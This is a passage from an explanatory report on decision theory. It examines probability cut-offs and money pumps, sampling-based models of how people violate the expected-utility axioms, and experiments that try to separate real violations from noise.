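A sampling agent fits the example better and doesn't violate continuity. It takes the kitten if the end of the world doesn't appear in its sample, and the sandwich if it does. With 1,000 draws, it takes the kitten 99.9999% of the time when the risk is one in a billion, and almost never when the risk is 1%. At a risk of about 1 in 1,443, it is indifferent, taking each half the time. MacIver's pattern of choices is therefore compatible with the axiom, provided that there is no sharp cutoff below which a probability becomes "functionally indistinct from 0".

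### Independence and the money pumps

The sampler can't avoid violating independence in this way, because scaling down both chances can still reverse its usual choice, as it did with smaller samples. With 1,000 draws, it practically always takes a 10% chance of 1,000,000 over a sure 10. If each option is available only 0.5% of the time, the choice is between a 0.05% chance of 1,000,000 and a 0.5% chance of 10, and the agent takes the chance of 10 about 60% of the time. An agent with a cut-off at 1 in 1,000 makes the same switch, since it ignores the 0.05% chance. In both choices, the option with the 1,000,000 prize has 10,000 times the expected utility of the other.

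Kosonen turns both kinds of violation into money pumps against cut-off rules. In the pump for continuity, an agent holds a ticket whose chance of winning is just below the cut-off, and a dealer offers a ticket exactly at the cut-off for a fee. The agent values its own ticket at nothing, so it will pay a substantial sum for a tiny increase in its chance of winning. Giving less weight to probabilities just above the cut-off reduces the fee, but a larger prize can raise it again. Kosonen doesn't find this pump very worrying, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for its money. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility also accepts near-certain losses when it pays Pascal's mugger.

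The pump for independence is more serious. With the numbers above and a cut-off at 1 in 1,000, it works as follows:

1. The agent holds a ticket with a 0.5% chance of 10. If the ticket wins, the agent may swap the 10 for a 10% chance of 1,000,000.
2. Before the draw, a dealer offers to exchange the ticket, for a small fee, for one with the same chance of 10 but no right to swap.
3. The agent foresees that it would make the swap. Keeping its ticket therefore means a 0.05% chance of 1,000,000, which it counts as worthless.
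4. It pays the fee and ends up with a 0.5% chance of 10, which it could have had for free by keeping the ticket and not swapping.

A defender might say that the free option was never available to the agent, because it would have swapped. Kosonen replies that the agent's preferences are at fault for making it swap, since an agent with different preferences could have kept the 10.

She then considers ways for the agent to protect itself. It could ignore its future choices and refuse the dealer's offer, but a dealer can exploit that policy by reversing the order of the trades. The agent starts with a 0.05% chance of 1,000,000 and pays to exchange it for a 0.5% chance of 10. If it wins the 10, it swaps that for a 10% chance of 1,000,000. Its overall chance of 1,000,000 is still 0.05%, but it has paid the fee.

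Another policy is to avoid any step that could lead to a plan the agent wouldn't choose from the full list of plans. In the original pump, both accepting and refusing lead to such a plan, so the agent can't use the policy to choose between them. A narrower policy forbids paying for something the agent could keep for free. That stops the original pump, but a dealer who sells the same ticket at two prices can still get the agent to pay the higher one. If the policy forbids that too, a dealer can get around it by changing the ticket's probabilities very slightly, so that it no longer counts as the same ticket.

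The most promising defence is to make a plan and stick to it. The agent resolves in advance not to swap the 10 if it wins, then refuses the dealer's offer. Kosonen grants that this is bearable when the agent passes up a gamble for a sure gain, but not in her version with losses. There the agent chooses between getting nothing for sure and a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. It prefers to get nothing. Now suppose it will face this choice only 0.2% of the time and will otherwise receive the trivial gain. Planning to gamble then carries an overall 0.098% chance of disaster, just below the cut-off, so the agent prefers that plan. If it sticks to the plan when the choice arrives, it accepts a 49% chance of disaster for almost nothing.

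Kosonen finds that no policy offers a plausible solution, and she defends the same conclusion in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024). She adds that preferring this plan is a problem even if nobody exploits the agent, because the agent would willingly commit to it beforehand.

The sampling agent can prefer the same plan. With 1,000 draws, it almost always chooses nothing rather than the gamble when it faces the choice directly. But if it will face the choice only 0.05% of the time, the disaster appears in only 22% of its sets of draws, and it picks the plan to gamble 55% of the time.

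## What simulated sampling models do

A sampler that draws outcomes in proportion to their probabilities overlooks rare catastrophes. Psychologists who think people decide by sampling have built agents that draw important outcomes more often, and simulated them on choices where people are known to violate the axioms.

### Utility-weighted sampling

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) proposes utility-weighted sampling, a form of importance sampling. One of its examples is Russian roulette, with a 5/6 chance of a thrill with utility 1 and a 1/6 chance of death with utility minus one billion. An agent that samples outcomes according to their probabilities needs 51 draws to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. A utility-weighted agent needs only one draw because it almost always samples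 death.

Write Δ for the utility an action gains or loses if a given outcome occurs. The agent draws each outcome with probability q, where

q ∝ p · |Δ|,

and p is the outcome's true probability. It gives each drawn outcome the weight w = p/q, which is proportional to 1/|Δ|, and estimates the action's value as

(w₁Δ₁ + … + wₛΔₛ) / (w₁ + … + wₛ),

where s is the number of draws.

Lieder and colleagues call this a rational use of limited time. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. As the number of draws s grows, the variance shrinks like 1/s and the squared bias like 1/s², so they neglect the bias and look for the sampling distribution with the smallest variance. That distribution is proportional to p times the distance between Δ and its average. The agent is still trying to estimate that average, so it substitutes a guess, usually 0. The method is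 meant for agents that have time for only a few draws, but neglecting the bias is justified only when there are many draws.

To choose between two lotteries, the agent draws pairs of outcomes, one from each lottery. Δ is the difference in utility between the two outcomes in a pair. Each weight cancels the size of its Δ, so the numerator depends only on how many pairs favour each option. The agent picks the option that has the higher utility in more pairs, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal.

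Under this counting rule, the agent chooses the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, at every sample size. In the choice between an 80% chance of 4 and a sure 3, for example, the gamble is ahead by 1 with probability 0.8 and behind by 3 with probability 0.2. Multiplying each probability by the size of the difference gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, so draws favour the gamble 57% of the time. In general, the total p·|Δ| of the pairs that favour L, minus the total of those that favour M, equals EU(L) − EU(M), so more than half of the draws favour the option with the higher expected utility. If the agent's utilities are exact, the preferences defined by its more frequent choices satisfy all four axioms, and the dice cycles disappear.

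Its average-estimate preferences are inconsistent instead. With one draw, the estimate is the Δ of the pair drawn. The agent draws large gaps more often, and each one also adds more to the average, so a gap counts in proportion to its square. The agent's estimate of the gamble's advantage over the sure 3 averages −0.71. Dividing both winning chances by four changes the average to +0.52. The agent that draws in proportion to probability has consistent average estimates but inconsistent majorities.

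### Noise and the Allais choices

Lieder and colleagues simulated a version of the Allais choices from Kahneman and Tversky (1979). One option gives a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of z dollars, and a 1% chance of nothing. The other gives a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 66% chance of z dollars. The independence axiom requires the same preference whatever z is. In the original experiment, 83% of people chose the first option when z was 0, but only 18% did when z was $2,400.

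The simulated agent drew ten pairs. It chose the $2,500 option 50.38% of the time when z was 0 and 44.34% of the time when z was $2,400. The option it chose more often therefore changed, though the reversal was far smaller than the one people show. Lieder and colleagues attribute the reversal to oversampling large gaps, such as $2,400 against nothing.

Oversampling alone can't reverse the majority, because the $2,500 option has the higher expected utility in both choices. By Lieder and colleagues' figures, 58% of draws favour that option when z is $2,400. Choosing by a count of ten such draws would select it about 69% of the time. The reversal also depends on random noise, which the model adds to every utility. The noise has a standard deviation of 17% of the range of payoffs, while the gap between $2,400 and $2,500 is 4% of that range. Noise therefore often flips the sign of the small gap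 but almost never flips the sign of the large one. Lieder and colleagues describe this mechanism when they explain another of their results.

Oversampling does explain the average estimates, which put the $2,500 option $75.54 behind when z is $2,400 and $3.25 ahead when z is 0.

It also explains their simulation of preference reversals, in which people put a higher price on one gamble and then choose the other. The agent priced an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2, then chose between them. It prices one gamble at a time, and without noise it would never draw an outcome worth 0, so it would price each gamble at its full prize, $1 and $2, although the two are worth the same on average. With noise, it priced the riskier gamble higher 67% of the time but chose the safer one 49% of the time. Its price and its choice conflicted in 42% of simulations, compared with almost 50% for people. If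 a price is the sure sum that the agent finds as good as the gamble, pricing the riskier gamble higher and choosing the safer one breaks transitivity.

### Sample-based expected utility

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, objected that utility-weighted sampling is optimal only for large samples. Their own model, sample-based expected utility, adjusts the sampling to the number of draws the agent expects to have time for:

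q ∝ p · |Δ| · √(1 + 1/(|Δ|√s)).

The extra factor is close to 1 when Δ is large and grows as Δ shrinks, so an agent with little time to decide gives ordinary outcomes more weight. As s grows, the factor tends to 1 and the distribution approaches that of Lieder and colleagues.

The formula is optimal only in the sense that it minimises an upper limit on the squared error, not the error itself. The derivation also assumes that a measure of the spread in utilities is at least 1, but this depends on the units of utility, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves arbitrary.

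Nobandegani and colleagues first applied the model to the "fourfold pattern". People tend to prefer a small chance of a prize to receiving its average payout for certain, but prefer the certain payout when the chance is large. With losses, both tendencies reverse. If the pattern for gains held at every prize size, no utility function could fit it. Under a utility function, preferring three-quarters of a prize to a 75% chance of it, at every size, implies preferring 42% of a prize to a 42% chance of it (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). But in the pattern, people prefer the gamble when the chance is below one half.

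With two draws, their model reproduced the fourfold pattern in its choice rates. The model of Lieder and colleagues, given the same utility function and no noise, did not reproduce the pattern in its choice rates, although its average estimates partly showed it. These results match the counting argument's prediction.

### How two draws produce the Allais pattern

*A Unified, Resource-Rational Account of the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Dubé, 2021) simulates 100,000 participants who make each choice using two draws. Besides the choices with z, they chose between a $4,000 prize with probability 0.8r and a $3,000 prize with probability r. This is the earlier scaling test of independence with larger prizes. The paper compares majorities, so it applies usually-chosen preference to a population.

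The last column below was calculated for this report and shows what the model would do if it tossed a coin whenever its two draws favoured different options.

| Option chosen | People | Model | Model with coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 option, z = 0 | 83% | 74.4% | 50.2% |
| $2,500 option, z = $2,400 | 18% | 29.5% | 54.1% |
| $4,000 option, r = 0.25 | 65% | 72.3% | 50.7% |
| $4,000 option, r = 1 | 20% | 27.6% | 52.6% |

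The model's rates look much like people's, but both reversals disappear with the coin toss.

In plain utility-weighted sampling, two conflicting draws cancel exactly, but here the square-root factor leaves a tiny remainder that favours the draw with the larger gap between payoffs. At r = 1, the draw favouring the $3,000 option pairs $3,000 with nothing, while the draw favouring the $4,000 option pairs $4,000 with $3,000. The agent therefore takes the $4,000 option only when both draws favour it, which happens 27.6% of the time. At r = 0.25, most conflicts are between a draw pairing $4,000 with nothing and a draw pairing $3,000 with nothing, and in those the agent takes the $4,000 option.

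The remainder is very small. At r = 1, conflicting draws lead the agent to estimate that the $4,000 option is worse by 0.2 units of utility, although each option is worth more than 900 units. An agent that couldn't detect a difference of one part in 4,000 would show no Allais reversal.

This also explains why the fourfold patterns persisted even when the agent expected 100 million times more draws than it got, a result that the 2018 paper presents as a strength. A larger expected number shrinks the remainder but never changes its sign, so the same option still wins the disagreements. The choice rates jump to those in the last column only in the limit, where the remainder is exactly zero.

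### The Ellsberg choices

Daniel Ellsberg's problem uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is yellow. They then choose between $100 if it is red or black and $100 if it is yellow or black. In the second choice, black pays the same in both bets, so anyone who prefers red to yellow in the first should prefer red or black in the second. In a 2012 experiment by Weber and Tan, 59.8% chose red, but only 28.5% chose red or black. The simulated rates, again with two draws, were 84.8% and 21.5%.

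The relevant principle is the counterpart of independence for events without stated probabilities. Nobandegani and colleagues supply the probabilities by assuming that the urn is equally likely to hold 60, 30 or no yellow balls. The bet on yellow then becomes a two-stage lottery with an overall one-in-three chance of $100, the same as the bet on red. The von Neumann-Morgenstern framework treats the two bets as the same lottery, so the model's agent also violates that assumption.

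This result may come from how the model splits gambles rather than from sampling. The model splits each second-stage gamble into a sure payment equal to its average and a gamble that averages zero. A two-thirds chance of $100 becomes a sure $66.67 plus a gamble that gains $33.33 or loses $66.67. The utility function weights losses roughly twice as heavily as gains. If the agent adds the values of the two parts, this bet has a utility of 12.6 instead of 33.4, even when calculated exactly, without sampling. Splitting only the ambiguous bets is therefore enough to make them look worse.

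### Cumulative independence and dominance

The psychologists Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete tested a less familiar consequence of the axioms, called cumulative independence, in 1998. One of their tests begins with these gambles:

- Safer: 50% chance of $2, 25% chance of $52, 25% chance of $56.
- Riskier: 50% chance of $2, 25% chance of $11, 25% chance of $97.

Suppose someone prefers the safer gamble. By independence, raising the shared $2 to $11 in both gambles shouldn't change that preference, and raising the safer gamble's $52 to $56 only improves it. The person should therefore prefer an even chance of $11 or $56 to a 75% chance of $11 and a 25% chance of $97. Someone who chooses the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second violates at least one of independence, transitivity and the preference for more money. A companion principle applies the same reasoning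 to a shared high payoff.

In *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Violation of Cumulative Independence*, Cao, Nobandegani and Shultz (2022) simulated all 27 tests of each principle. Their agents used one to six draws, with equal numbers of agents using each. For both principles, the simulated frequencies of the four possible pairs of answers correlated at about 0.80 with people's.

Two features of the method make this hard to interpret. Every simulated agent deletes shared outcomes from the three-outcome gambles but not from the two-outcome ones, so it simplifies only the first choice in each test. This can create an inconsistency before any sampling begins. The analysis also treats each single choice as a preference. Suppose an agent picks the safer gamble 60% of the time in the first choice and 70% in the second. If its choices are independent, it gives the forbidden pair of answers 18%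 of the time, even though its usual preferences obey the principle.

Stochastic dominance is a more basic requirement. In Birnbaum's experiments, people chose between gambles such as these:

- Better: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12.
- Worse: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12.

The better gamble is more likely to pay at least $96, equally likely to pay at least $90, and more likely to pay at least $14, so any expected utility maximiser who likes money prefers it.

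In *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance*, Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues (2022) simulated seven of Birnbaum's experiments, which had 1,802 participants. The simulated agents used one to ten draws, and half of them first set aside each gamble's smallest payoff as a sure gain. In the first five experiments, the correlations between the agents' violation rates and people's ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. In the sixth, which used gambles with five outcomes, including losses, 63% of people and 54.8% of agents chose the worse gamble. In the seventh, the agents' violation rates were 8 to 12 percentage points below people's.

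A simulated agent that chooses the dominated gamble more than half the time commits a violation under the definition that treats the usually chosen option as preferred. Oversampling large gaps can't cause this, because the counting argument shows that the dominating gamble would still be chosen most of the time. The cause must be the initial simplification or the square-root factor.

### Decoys and betweenness

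A decoy is a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Adding it can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Farmer (2016) notes that this violates regularity, also called monotonicity.

The plain sampler evaluates each option separately, so it can't show this effect. *Decoy Effect and Violation of Betweenness in Risky Decision Making* obtains the decoy effect from sample-based expected utility by having the agent compare options in pairs. As a simple example (not from the paper), suppose options T and C each beat the other half the time, T always beats the decoy, and C beats it 70% of the time. The agent picks the option with the most wins and breaks ties at random. Adding the decoy raises T's share from 50% to 55% and lowers C's to 40%.

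The same paper applies the model to violations of betweenness, a consequence of independence that requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. *Contextual Effects in Value-Based Decision Making* extends the model to two further effects of changing the menu: people choose an option more often when it is a compromise between others, and less often when a similar option is added. These papers change the comparison procedure as well as the sampling, so their results don't show that sampling alone produces the effects.

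### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Its average payout is infinite, yet people bid only a few dollars to play. Such low bids don't violate the axioms, because a person whose utility grows slowly enough with money should bid little.

*A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) used one draw per bidder and reproduced four experimental findings: limiting the number of tosses barely changes bids, repeating the game raises them, bids are usually below twice the smallest payoff, and bids rise in proportion to that payoff.

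The paper also sets the utility of x dollars at x^0.35. An exact expected utility maximiser with that function would pay about $2.50 for the game, or $2.03 if the game stopped after three tosses. Its bid would rise in proportion to the smallest payoff. The utility function therefore produces small bids and two of the four findings without any sampling. With the exponent of 0.85 that the group uses elsewhere, the exact maximiser would pay $6.74.

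### Settings that change between simulations

The papers on sample-based expected utility describe it as a unified account of many effects, but its settings vary with the problem:

| Problem | Draws | Utility of a gain x | Step before sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold pattern by probability | 2 | x^0.85 | None |
| Allais | 2 | x^0.85 | None |
| Ellsberg | 2 | x^0.85 | Split second-stage gambles |
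| Cumulative independence | 1 to 6 | x^0.85, applied to differences in money | Delete shared outcomes |
| Stochastic dominance | 1 to 10 | x^0.85 | Half set aside the smallest payoff |
| St. Petersburg | 1 | x^0.35 | None |

The researchers knew the human results when they chose these settings. Cao and colleagues point out that they didn't tune the utility function to improve the fit, and that real people probably vary in how they simplify gambles. Xia and colleagues leave comparison with rival models to future work. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence that the sampling matters, because a model without sampling might do as well.

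In a stricter test, Lieder and colleagues estimated their model's settings from one set of choices in a prediction tournament and used them to predict 60 new choices. The model's predicted choice rates had a correlation of 0.88 with people's actual rates, compared with 0.92 for the two best rival models, and it predicted the majority's choice in 87% of cases. But it needed different settings for different experiments, with ten draws for described gambles and four or two for gambles learned from experience.

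Evidence about extreme outcomes doesn't clearly favour oversampling either. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learned from experience gave rare outcomes too little weight and extreme ones too much, and that the effect of rarity was considerably larger. Sampling outcomes in proportion to their probability can explain the neglect of rare outcomes without weighting by utility.

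The simulations show that an agent can aim at expected utility and still break the axioms in ways that resemble human choices. This doesn't establish that people sample this way, because an agent can also produce the Allais pattern by sampling something other than outcomes.

### Sampling one's own preferences

Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues (2017), in *Boundedly Rational Expected Utility Theory*, describe an agent that calculates every expected utility exactly but isn't sure how much it values the outcomes. It has a set of utility functions, representing different states of mind. To choose between two lotteries, it works as follows:

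1. It draws a utility function at random and finds the sure sum that each lottery is worth under it.
2. It records the difference between the two sums, in money.
3. It repeats this and keeps a running average of the differences.
4. It stops when a statistical test gives it enough confidence that the average isn't zero, and picks the option that the average favours.

The confidence it demands falls with each draw, so it doesn't deliberate forever over a close choice.

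With a single draw, this would be an agent with random tastes, which satisfies linearity. Averaging over draws breaks independence. Suppose the agent has two equally likely utility functions, money itself and its square root, and must choose between an 80% chance of 4 and a sure 3. The gamble is worth a sure 3.20 under the first function and 2.56 under the second. The average is 2.88, so after long deliberation the agent takes the sure 3. If both winning chances are divided by four, the 20% chance of 4 is worth 0.80 or 0.16, an average of 0.48, and the 25% chance of 3 is worth 0.75 or about 0.19, an average of 0.47. The agent now prefers the chance of 4.

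Each utility function ranks the options the same way in both choices. The cautious one ranks the 3 higher, but the margin shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.03, while the other function's margin in favour of the 4 shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.05. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues prove that this happens for any set of at least two different power functions. If unlimited deliberation leaves the agent indifferent between the two original lotteries, it will strictly prefer the riskier one after both chances are scaled down.

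Their simulations show the same reversal with limited deliberation. In one set, the safer option had higher expected utility under 51% of the utility functions in both the original and the scaled-down choice, yet the agent usually took the safer option in the original choice and the riskier one in the scaled-down choice. Repeated draws also make the agent's choices vary less from run to run. In another example, a sure 30 had higher expected utility than an 80% chance of 40 under 73% of the functions, and the agent took the sure 30 in 92% of runs.

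The agent's choices still fit much of the standard theory. It never picks a dominated lottery, because none of its utility functions gives one the higher value. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity in the limit of unlimited deliberation but can violate the strong version. It violates betweenness only slightly, with choice rates of 48% or 53% where the theory requires 50%, even after long deliberation. In the limit, the agent ranks lotteries by their average money value. That ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so independence is the only one of the four axioms that fails.

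Independence fails because the agent averages money values. If the agent put its utility functions on a common scale and averaged those instead, the result would be a utility function, and independence would hold in the limit. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues reject this method because nothing establishes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes feels equally large in every state of mind. Money provides a common unit, but using it makes the weight of each state of mind depend on the lotteries being compared.

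The models differ on dominance and the effect of longer deliberation. In sample-based expected utility, the simulated agents often choose dominated gambles, while an agent that samples its own utility functions never does. Lieder and colleagues expect the biases in their model to shrink as the agent draws more outcomes. In Navarro-Martinez and colleagues' model, longer deliberation strengthens the Allais pattern because the agent's choices come closer to a ranking that itself violates independence.

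## What experiments with people show

Simulated agents can match the majorities in Allais's choices, but a majority in an experiment doesn't show that anyone violated an axiom. The axioms concern preferences over all lotteries, and an experimenter sees at most a few hundred choices per person, so a real violation may not show up. Some of those choices would also come out differently if repeated, so an apparent violation may be noise.

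### What a finite set of choices can rule out

Suppose an observer knows only that someone chose A over B and D over C in the Allais choices. No utility function fits both answers, but Lim and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that checking each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom against the two choices would find no violation. Independence links a pair of lotteries to mixtures of that pair with a third lottery. Both Allais pairs are mixtures of a simpler pair, a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million, but the person never faced that choice, and neither Allais pair is a mixture of the other.

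Lim and Strzalecki replace independence with a condition that applies directly to the recorded choices. Subtract one lottery from another by subtracting the probability of each outcome. Strong independence then says:

If p₁ is preferred to q₁, and p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some λ > 0, then p₂ is preferred to q₂.

Moving from B to A raises the chance of one million by 11 percentage points, and lowers the chance of five million by 10 points and the chance of nothing by 1. Moving from D to C makes the same changes, so λ is 1, and anyone who prefers A must prefer C.

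Some contradictions appear only when three or more choices are combined. Suppose a person chooses 4 over 0, a sure 3 over a 60% chance of 4, and a 50% chance of 4 over a sure 3. Any two of these choices fit some utility function, but all three together do not. The general condition covers such cases by requiring a person to choose one lottery over another whenever the difference between them is a sum of differences between lotteries the person chose and those they rejected, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. Lim and Strzalecki prove that n choices fit some utility function if and only if they meet this condition for groups of up to n choices. A computer can search for a utility function directly, which is faster than checking the axioms.

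The same result shows a weakness in experiments that draw their lotteries at random. If the prizes come from a continuous range, they almost never repeat, so each question introduces new outcomes whose utilities can take whatever values the answer requires. Any set of answers then fits expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki found no violations in choices13k, the largest collection of choices between lotteries, until they also assumed that more money is better. They then found violations in 414 of the 2,035 participants whose questions allowed one. Participants saw each pair five times, and this count treats the option they chose more often as the preferred one. To test independence itself, an experimenter has to choose the lotteries deliberately, as Allais did.

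### How noise imitates a violation

The most common test of independence scales down two winning chances by the same factor. Many people prefer a sure 3 to an 80% chance of 4, but prefer a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. Economists call this the common-ratio effect.

Noise can produce much the same pattern. For a person whose utility is the square root of money, the sure 3 is worth 1.73 and the gamble 1.6, a gap of 0.13. Dividing both chances by four shrinks the gap to 0.03. If the person's choices follow the logit rule with a sensitivity of 15, they take the safer option 88% of the time in the original choice and 62% in the scaled-down one. If the two choices are independent, they show the common-ratio effect 33% of the time and the opposite pattern only 8%, even though their utility function never changes and they favour the safer option in both choices.

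In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual experiments therefore reveal little about preferences. They ask for valuations instead. A participant might state what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4, and then what sum at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 4. Expected utility requires the same sum both times. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic difference of the kind the common-ratio effect would imply. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and used these to show how noise can create the effect in people whose preferences don't have it.

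Conclusions from valuations also depend on assumptions about noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prove that average valuations can take almost any values under expected utility if the noise affects utility and the utility function is curved. For the person with square-root utility, the correct answer to both questions is 2.56. If an error raises or lowers the utility of the option they are valuing by 0.1, with equal chance, their answers to the first question are 2.89 or 2.25, which average 2.57. In the scaled-down question the same error has four times the effect, so their answers are 4 or 1.44, which average 2.72. This bias would create a common-ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues didn't find one, but other kinds of noise could hide a real effect.

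### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a different test, based on which option people choose more than half the time. If that option changes when both chances are scaled down, expected utility fails. This test applies the independence axiom to the option a person usually chooses. The person with square-root utility passes, choosing the same option 88% of the time before the scaling and 62% after.

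They applied the test to 143 earlier experiments. The majority switched in the direction of the common-ratio effect in 41% of them and in the other direction in 7%. An earlier analysis, which used a less demanding comparison, had found that 78% were consistent with the effect. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, each kind of switch occurred in 10% of cases.

The choice of lotteries probably accounts for much of this difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that most earlier experiments used a narrow range of prizes and probabilities, and that the effect weakens outside it. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports that the effect can appear, disappear or reverse depending on the experiment's design and parameters. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) found that valuations over a wide range of lotteries also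 varied systematically with the lotteries' parameters, and differed a great deal between people.

A change in a group's majority choice can look like a violation of expected utility even when every member satisfies it apart from symmetric noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer the sure amount by 3 units of utility, 40% prefer the gamble by 6, and all of them follow the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1. In the original choice, 57% of answers favour the sure amount. When both chances of winning are divided by four, only 48% favour the safer option. The utility differences are also divided by four, and the smaller group then makes fewer errors than the larger one because its preferences are stronger. This could explain the 41% against 7% only if, in many different experiments, people who like the gamble preferred it more strongly than others preferred the sure amount.

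The test also doesn't distinguish unusual preferences from the effects of small samples. An agent that draws three outcomes from each option chooses a 79% chance of 4 over a sure 3 only 49% of the time. Halving both chances raises this to 54%. The agent therefore shows the usual human reversal, although its utility equals money and its estimates are correct on average.

### Two ways to control for noise

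One solution is to keep the gap in expected utility the same in both choices. Lim and Strzalecki keep the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, but change the gamble offered as the alternative to a sure 3. The new gamble pays 4 with probability 20%, 3 with probability 75% and otherwise nothing. In both choices, taking the riskier option means giving up a 25% chance of 3 for a 20% chance of 4. If utility equals money, the gap is 0.05 each time, compared with 0.20 and 0.05 in the standard test. Noise that depends only on the gap then produces the same choice rates in both, and so do random tastes.

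A sampling agent also fails this test. With one draw from each option, it takes the riskier option 57.5% of the time against the sure 3 and 50% of the time in the other choice. People who show the common-ratio effect would instead take the riskier option less often against the sure 3 than in the other choice. An experimenter who checks the direction of the difference can therefore distinguish one-draw sampling from both the common-ratio effect and ordinary noise.

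A second approach uses response times, because people tend to decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between options. In Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues' *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, 115 students in Zurich faced each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times. The method infers that a person prefers lottery x to lottery y if, for every time limit t, they chose x within t seconds at least as many times as they chose y, and more times for some t.

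The condition settled the direction of preference in almost 90% of cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that noise could explain the earlier evidence, but conclude that the common-ratio effect and Allais's original pattern are frequent in the preferences they inferred. No combination of expected utility and noise in the large family they consider can reproduce those cases. When the condition fails, the direction of preference can't be inferred, so the number of violations found is a minimum.

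How well the method works for a sampling agent depends on what determines the agent's speed. An agent that draws once from a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 4 chooses it over a sure 3 two-thirds of the time, although the sure 3 has the higher expected utility. The agent perceives a gap of 1 when it takes the gamble and a gap of 3 when it takes the sure 3. If larger gaps make it faster, its fastest choices are all of the sure 3, and the method correctly yields no preference for the gamble. If every draw takes the same time and the agent then acts at once, both choices are equally fast. The method then yields a preference for the gamble, which contradicts the agent's average estimates.

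### When choices and prices disagree

Noise can also make people with stable preferences appear to reverse them between choosing and pricing. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that unequal noise in choices and valuations can produce such reversals, which psychologists have often taken as evidence that people have no stable preferences to measure. For instance, someone who prefers the safer lottery might choose it 90% of the time but value it more highly only 60% of the time. A single preference can explain both figures because both are above one half, but an experiment with many such people would find a 30-point gap between choices and valuations.

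One analysis covered 323 experiments from earlier work and 424 from two recent studies. In roughly 70% to 80% of these, people looked more cautious when choosing between options than when valuing them. But even with strict assumptions about noise, statistical tests ruled out stable preferences in only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

A more powerful test linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations. It assumed that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, and it rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. A rejection could also mean that the assumption of normality is wrong. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. Valuations seem to differ from choices by more than noise, which makes it harder to use them to settle the common-ratio dispute.

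### All the axioms, person by person

Allais-type tests assume that people have a complete and transitive ranking and prefer better odds of more money. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested those assumptions along with independence. Each of 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA made 50 investment decisions, dividing a budget among three assets whose prices varied. There were three equally likely states, and each asset paid one token in its own state and nothing in the others. Buying less of a cheaper asset than of a more expensive one is a clear mistake, because swapping the two amounts gives the same odds of each payoff for less money.

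To measure the size of a person's violations, they calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and a score of 0.9 means that the person may have wasted up to 10% of the budget. Each student received three scores:

| Requirement | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A stable ranking of portfolios | 16.1% | 63.1% |
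| A stable ranking that also respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average score was 0.875 for the second requirement and 0.852 for the third. By this measure, the average student lost 12.5% of the budget to unstable rankings and dominated choices, and adding independence raised the loss by only 2.3 percentage points. For 85.1% of students, the loss from unstable rankings and dominated choices was larger than the loss added by independence. For 38.7%, expected utility fitted their choices exactly as well as the second requirement did.

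Theories that drop independence but keep the other axioms can therefore improve only slightly on expected utility in this setting. Theories that allow circular preferences do no better, because every student whose choices contained a cycle also made a pair of decisions that directly contradicted each other, which a complete but intransitive preference can't explain.

We can't tell from the scores why the rankings were unstable. An expected utility maximiser who often misjudged the best portfolio would also lose much more on the first comparison than on the second, and so would some sampling agents. For example, an agent that imagined one state at a time would spend its whole budget on that state's asset, which would be the most expensive of the three a third of the time.

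### Repeating the same choices

Giving people the same choice several times provides some idea of how much their choices vary. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024), later retitled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people in Scotland and Germany the same 15 menus five times, without feedback. Each menu contained two to four lotteries over small sums. Participants could also decline to choose, but they would pay a fee of 0.50 pounds or euros if the computer picked that decision for payment. This option let the researchers test completeness, which most experiments force people to satisfy.

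The table gives the number of participants out of 308.

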